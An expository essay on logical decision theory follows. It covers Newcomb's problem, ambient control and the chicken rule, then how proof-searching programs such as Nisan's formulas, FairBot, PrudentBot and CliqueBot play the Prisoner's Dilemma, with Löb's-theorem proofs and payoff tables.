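A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* suggests that taking both boxes might be correct, because an agent that reasons in PA doesn't know that the predictor's system is consistent and so has no reason to trust its prediction. The commenter still found the agent's reasoning worrying, because PA proves that taking one box yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000. If PA proved both, one could dismiss the proofs as spurious, and if it proved neither, it would at least be clear that the agent doesn't know the payoff. Instead, the agent has only a proof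 of 0, although the program "return 1" would get the 1,000,000 from the same predictor.

### Whose task is it to recognise a copy?

In `U1` the programmer has effectively told the agent that the forecast is a copy of its choice, while in `U2` the agent has to find this out. Nesov argues that the problem statement shouldn't specify how the world depends on the agent's decision, and that the agent should reconstruct this dependence from the definitions of both programs. He calls this *ambient control*, because the agent may affect the world from any place where something provably depends on its decision.

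Dai's proposal in *Towards a New Decision Theory* was less definite. His agent searches the world program for calls to itself with the input it has received, then chooses the output with the best consequences. As Nesov describes it, Dai left the logical inferences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". That module would have to infer that a predictor under another name gives the same answer as the agent. Functional decision theory, which *On Functional Decision Theory* examines critically, similarly lacks an account of what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output, including which other programs would change with it.

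In the discussion of *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a reader thought that agents should have to discover that two players are identical, and that neither the world program nor the agents should contain this knowledge ready-made. Slepnev replied that it must be possible to derive the equality by inspecting the whole program. He called this a very strong condition, but one that a programmer can satisfy.

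There is a good case for testing whether an agent can recognise its copies. An agent that needs them labelled relies on someone else to solve much of the problem, and it would take both boxes in `U2` even when a short proof shows that the two programs return the same output. But no agent can recognise every copy, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same output. If nothing in U makes the equality provable, an agent's failure to recognise a copy doesn't show that it overlooked something.

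The programmer might then supply the fact directly. A reply in the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs* allows for an agent that knows things about the world program that it couldn't infer from the text, or not in time. This works for the predictor whose accuracy depends on the consistency of PA. If the programmer adds "A()=P()" to S as an axiom, the agent takes one box.

Adding the equality to S as an axiom doesn't work when the agent can simulate the predictor. S would prove "P()=1" or "P()=2" by tracing P, and the new axiom would turn this into a proof of the agent's own action, so S could not be sound if the agent follows the chicken rule. The equality may have been true of the original agent, but an agent that consults the enlarged S is a different program.

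## The Prisoner's Dilemma between separately written players

A predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to match the agent's choice, but the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has its own payoffs, and the two players may be searching for proofs about each other. Slepnev warned in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that an agent "will fail miserably" if it tries to reason about a different agent as it does about itself.

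### Two calls to two programs

If the other player runs a program B, the world program becomes:

```
def U():
    payoff = {(C, C): 2, (C, D): 0, (D, C): 3, (D, D): 1}
    return payoff[(A(), B())]
```

When both calls went to A, supposing a value for A() fixed the result of both. Now supposing A()=C only turns the last line into `payoff[(C, B())]`, which is 2 or 0. The statement "A()=C implies U()=2" therefore no longer follows from the text of U. S must also prove "A()=C implies B()=C", so the agent's choice depends on what S can prove about B.

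| S proves that B | Cooperating yields | Defecting yields | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 2 | 3 | D |
| always defects | 0 | 1 | D |
| makes the same move as A | 2 | 1 | C |
| makes the opposite move | 0 | 3 | D |

If S proves none of these, at least one move has no single provable utility. The agent has a reason to cooperate only if S proves that the moves match. A programmer who builds a predictor to match the agent can add that fact as an axiom, but there is no guarantee that B will match A. If B also acts on proofs, a proof about B's move must account for what B can prove about A, which in turn depends on what A can prove about B.

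### Two formulas that cooperate

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, showed that two separate players can nevertheless cooperate. The players are formulas of PA. They share one definition, but each has its own index i, 0 or 1, which determines whose payoff it considers. Written like a program, the definition is:

```
def A(U, i):
    if PA proves "A(U, i)=C": return D
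    if PA proves "A(U, i)=D": return C
    if, for some numbers a > b, PA proves
            "A(U, i)=C implies that player i gets a" and
            "A(U, i)=D implies that player i gets b": return C
    return D
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule. The third makes the player cooperate if PA proves that cooperating is better. Otherwise, the player defects. The definition refers to itself, which the *diagonal lemma* permits in arithmetic, much as quining permits it in programs.

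No ordinary program can compute these players' moves. If one could, PA could prove each move by tracing the program's run, and the chicken rule would then make the player do the opposite. Nisan first described part of the definition as computable, but corrected this after a reader's questions.

Nisan's payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, each lower by one than the payoffs used so far. The proof depends only on their order, so this section keeps the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0.

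As with the oracle agent, the chicken rule applies only if PA proves its own inconsistency. In that case, the first line makes both players defect if PA is inconsistent, and the second line makes both cooperate if PA is consistent. PA can prove all of this.

Now write A₀ and A₁ for the two players' moves.

1. Assume that the rule doesn't apply, and suppose that player 0 cooperates. PA has then proved that cooperating yields this player some a, that defecting yields some b, and that a is greater than b.
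2. Cooperating can only yield 2 or 0, and defecting can only yield 3 or 1. If a or b were any other number, PA could refute the corresponding move, and the rule would apply. So a is 2 and b is 1.
3. Player 0 gets 2 for cooperating only if player 1 cooperates too, and 1 for defecting only if player 1 defects too. PA has therefore proved that the moves match.
4. It follows in PA that player 1 also gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. So player 1 cooperates.
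5. The same argument works with the players exchanged. If the rule doesn't apply, the moves therefore match.
6. If the rule does apply, the players both defect or both cooperate, so the moves match in this case too. PA can carry out all these steps, so it proves A₀=A₁.
7. PA therefore proves the figures 2 and 1 for each player. As long as the rule doesn't apply, both cooperate.

The last step assumes that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Nisan states this as the assumption that PA remains consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom.

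Nisan's first proof was shorter and used Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the moves match, the third line succeeds for both players, so the moves do match. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the moves match. Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent shouldn't need the theorem here and suspected that Nisan had accidentally treated the two moves differently. Nisan later found the seven-step proof without changing the definition.

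A commenter suggested using bounds instead of exact utilities. The player would cooperate if PA proves, for some number a, that cooperating yields at least a and defecting yields at most a. This helps in worlds where a move has no single provable utility, but the player still needs information about the other player. Without that information, PA proves only that cooperating yields at least 0 and defecting yields at most 3.

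### The same players with the labels swapped

The definition treats the two moves differently, since a player needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Nisan therefore also considered the game in which the effects of C and D are swapped. Each player then, in effect, defects if PA proves that defecting is better, and otherwise cooperates.

Proving that these players cooperate requires showing that PA has no proof in favour of defecting. Nisan at first only conjectured this. The missing technical step was to show that PA itself proves that whenever two numbers differ, PA can prove that they differ.

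Suppose that the chicken rule doesn't apply and that one player defects. PA has then proved that defecting is better, by proving that the other player always cooperates, that the other player always defects, or that the two players always make opposite moves. The first two are impossible because PA can't prove either player's move if the rule doesn't apply. In the third case, PA also proves that defecting is better for the other player, so both defect.

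The moves therefore match again, and PA can prove that they do. It can then prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. PA can't also prove a different utility for either move, because it could then refute that move. There is therefore no proof that defecting is better, and both players cooperate by default.

The two results don't extend to a game between one player of each kind. Suppose the first player defects by default and the second cooperates by default. The level method for provability logic then gives these moves.

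| Level | First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | 3, 0 |
| 1 | C | D | 0, 3 |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 |
| 3 and above | D | C | 3, 0 |

At levels 0 and 1, the chicken rule makes the players choose opposite moves. At level 2, PA therefore proves for each player that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect. But each then gets 1 for defecting, so from level 3 on, defecting has no single provable utility for either player. Each plays its default, and the second player gets 0. Nisan's players cooperate partly because they also make the same move as each other whenever the chicken rule applies.

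### An opponent that cooperates if the moves match

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader asked how Slepnev's agent A would do against a player B that cooperates if and only if both players make the same move. Taken literally, this rule is contradictory against a program that always defects. If B defects, the moves match and B should have cooperated; if B cooperates, they don't match and B should have defected. Slepnev therefore took B to cooperate exactly if S *proves* "A()=B()". He argued that B would defect and A would break down:

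1. S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that A won't apply the chicken rule.
2. S therefore can't prove "A()=B()", and B defects.
3. S can't prove that B defects, so A can't find proofs that each of its moves leads to B's defection.
4. If A found proofs for both moves and one of them promised B's cooperation, A would make that move. B would then have to cooperate, but by line 2 it defects.
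5. A therefore lacks a utility for at least one move and breaks down.

The reader found the mistake in line 2. S can prove "A()=A()" without knowing whether A applies the chicken rule, so uncertainty about the rule doesn't prevent a proof that two players match. The reader had also meant B to have its own chicken rule, which makes the players more alike.

Line 3 has a smaller gap, because A can break down instead of cooperating or defecting. S could prove that B defects if A cooperates and also if A defects, but not prove that B defects in every case. The reader doubted that this gap would change the result.

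Slepnev accepted both corrections but couldn't solve the problem. The exchange produced the proofs of when the chicken rule applies to an agent with two actions. S can carry out those proofs too, so it can prove that players that run their checks in the same order make the same move whenever the rule applies.

The reader then distinguished several versions of B by what they do without a proof. One version defects, while others break down if S can neither prove nor refute the relevant statements. The reader thought that the version most like A would cooperate with A, and that this made it more likely that the simplest version would too. Slepnev replied that these conclusions might be right but that the proofs were vague, and the exchange left the question open.

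The level method gives an answer for the simplest version, which defects whenever it finds no proof. In this table, S is PA and A checks C before D. A's move comes first in each pair.

| Level | Moves if B has no chicken rule | A's payoff | Moves if B has the same rule as A | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | 2 | C, C | 2 |
| 1 | D, C | 3 | D, D | 1 |
| 2 | D, D | 1 | C, C | 2 |
| 3 and above | A breaks down, D | none | C, C | 2 |

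Without the rule, B still cooperates at level 1, where A's own rule makes A defect. The moves differ there, so PA can't prove that they match. So Slepnev reached the correct conclusion for the B he had described, but by an incorrect argument.

If B has the rule and checks its moves in the same order as A, the moves match at every level. PA proves this, and both players cooperate, as the reader expected. If B checks the moves in the opposite order, A fails again.

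### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Programs can cooperate in a much simpler way, without utilities or proofs. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld describes a game in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can add 1 dollar to their own winnings or 3 dollars to the other player's. The game changes because each program can read the other's code. Using programs makes little difference by itself, since a program that loops ten times and then cooperates is just another way to cooperate.

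The economist Ken Binmore considered such an exchange of code in the 1980s, although he still thought cooperation was irrational. According to Barasz and colleagues, Howard and McAfee each later described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz later pointed out that two such programs form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose code. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the opponent defects and that player gets at most 1.

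Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a defector, but it compares texts rather than behaviour. If one programmer changes a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to decide in advance which ones deserve cooperation.

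Running the opponent's code to predict its move does not work either, because two programs that did this would run each other forever.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem compatible with their rule, so it isn't obvious which will happen.

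Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that the two FairBots cooperate. The proof works even if the programs have different text. Let F be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and G the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □ means "PA proves".

1. From the two programs, PA proves □G → F and □F → G.
2. If PA proves "F and G", it proves F and it proves G. By line 1, both programs then cooperate.
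3. PA can carry out line 2, so it proves □(F and G) → (F and G).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "F and G".

The programs cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects without one. If two programs instead cooperated by default, and defected only when PA proved that the other defects, both would defect. If PA proved that both defect, then both would defect, so Löb's theorem would again supply a proof that both defect.

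FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, even if they use formal systems that contradict each other. For example, one may search for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and the other in PA plus "PA is consistent". They still cooperate because the proof above uses only what both systems share.

### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot as defined needs an oracle, but a program can instead check all proofs up to some length N. One might expect two such programs to defect, because a proof that traces the opponent's search is longer than N.

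Barasz and colleagues note that two length-limited FairBots do cooperate if N is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof uses what would follow if a search succeeded, without tracing either search, so it has to include the number N but doesn't have to go through N steps. As N increases, the proof grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits under it.

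The same theorem covers other pairs of programs in which each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Unlike Nisan's formulas, these are ordinary programs that always finish, though checking every proof up to N could take impractically long.

### Defecting against a program that always cooperates

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something worse. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by staying mild. The person would cooperate by going out, but nobody would infect their friends to repay a virus.

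Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass. The second condition needs the stronger system because PA alone can't rule out its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove that the defector cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate with it.

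PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program looked only at what PA proves about the opponent's move against that program. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program therefore can't distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates, and has to treat them alike.

A program's reward also depends on which opponents it meets. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA proves will cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot gets 1 from it, while a program that always cooperates gets 2. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, but its existence makes it hard to say in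 what sense PrudentBot is best.

### Which programs consider their payoffs

CliqueBot compares texts, while FairBot and PrudentBot look for proofs about moves. None of the three uses conditional utility statements, and the matching player B also ignores its payoffs. Of the players compared here, only Nisan's formulas and Slepnev's agent work out what each move would yield and compare the results.

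FairBots and Nisan's players act differently if mutual defection gives each player 2 and mutual cooperation gives each player 1, with the other two payoffs as before. Two FairBots still cooperate and get 1 each. Two of Nisan's players find that their moves match and that defecting therefore yields more, so they defect and get 2 each.

But Nisan's players don't do better in every game. The next table gives each program's payoff against several opponents in the usual game, assuming that PA is sound.

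| Program | Always C | Always D | Exact copy | Copy with a changed comment | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nisan's player | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Nisan's player gets only 1 against FairBot because of the chicken rule. FairBot needs an unconditional proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, but if PA is sound, it never proves the move of a player with this rule. This lowers the player's payoff by 1. The rule was harmless in the twin game, where S only had to prove that the moves match.

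### Unequal payoffs

If the players have equal payoffs, both consider the same four numbers. If their payoffs differ, they search for proofs of different statements, and exchanging their names in a proof about one player's search no longer gives a proof about the other's. Nisan left the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs as an open question.

Nisan's players can still cooperate when their payoffs differ in size. If one player's payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the other's are 30, 20, 10 and 0, the seven steps still work, because each step depends only on how a player ranks its own payoffs. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the chicken rule still makes their moves match whenever it applies.

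Games are harder when several outcomes are better than mutual defection and the players prefer different ones. Suppose there are two ways to cooperate. The players get 4 and 2 if both choose the first, 2 and 4 if both choose the second, and 1 each otherwise. Suppose also that one player chooses the first way only if it finds a proof that the other does, and the other player does the same with the second way. If PA is sound, neither finds its proof, and both get 1.

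A participant in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* saw this difficulty in the solutions known at the time, which worked for different programs only because they favoured one outcome in advance, as FairBot favours mutual cooperation. Symmetry suggests which outcome to favour when the payoffs are equal, but not in the game with two ways to cooperate.

Programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot can be written for other finite games, but Barasz and colleagues found that this only turns the game into a coordination or bargaining problem and does not show how to solve it. The problem is harder with more players. If three programs must divide a prize by majority vote, and lose it if no majority agrees, they have to settle who belongs to the majority as well as how much each member gets.

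As in the game of writing down numbers from 0 to 10, a player that can predict its opponent may get less than its opponent does. In the game with two ways to cooperate, a one-line program that always chooses the first way gets 4, while an opponent that proves this and makes the best reply gets 2. If both players submit programs that always choose the way they each prefer, they get 1 each. Slepnev listed this kind of "proof warfare" as a subject for further work, along with the question of what a player should want others to be able to prove about it.
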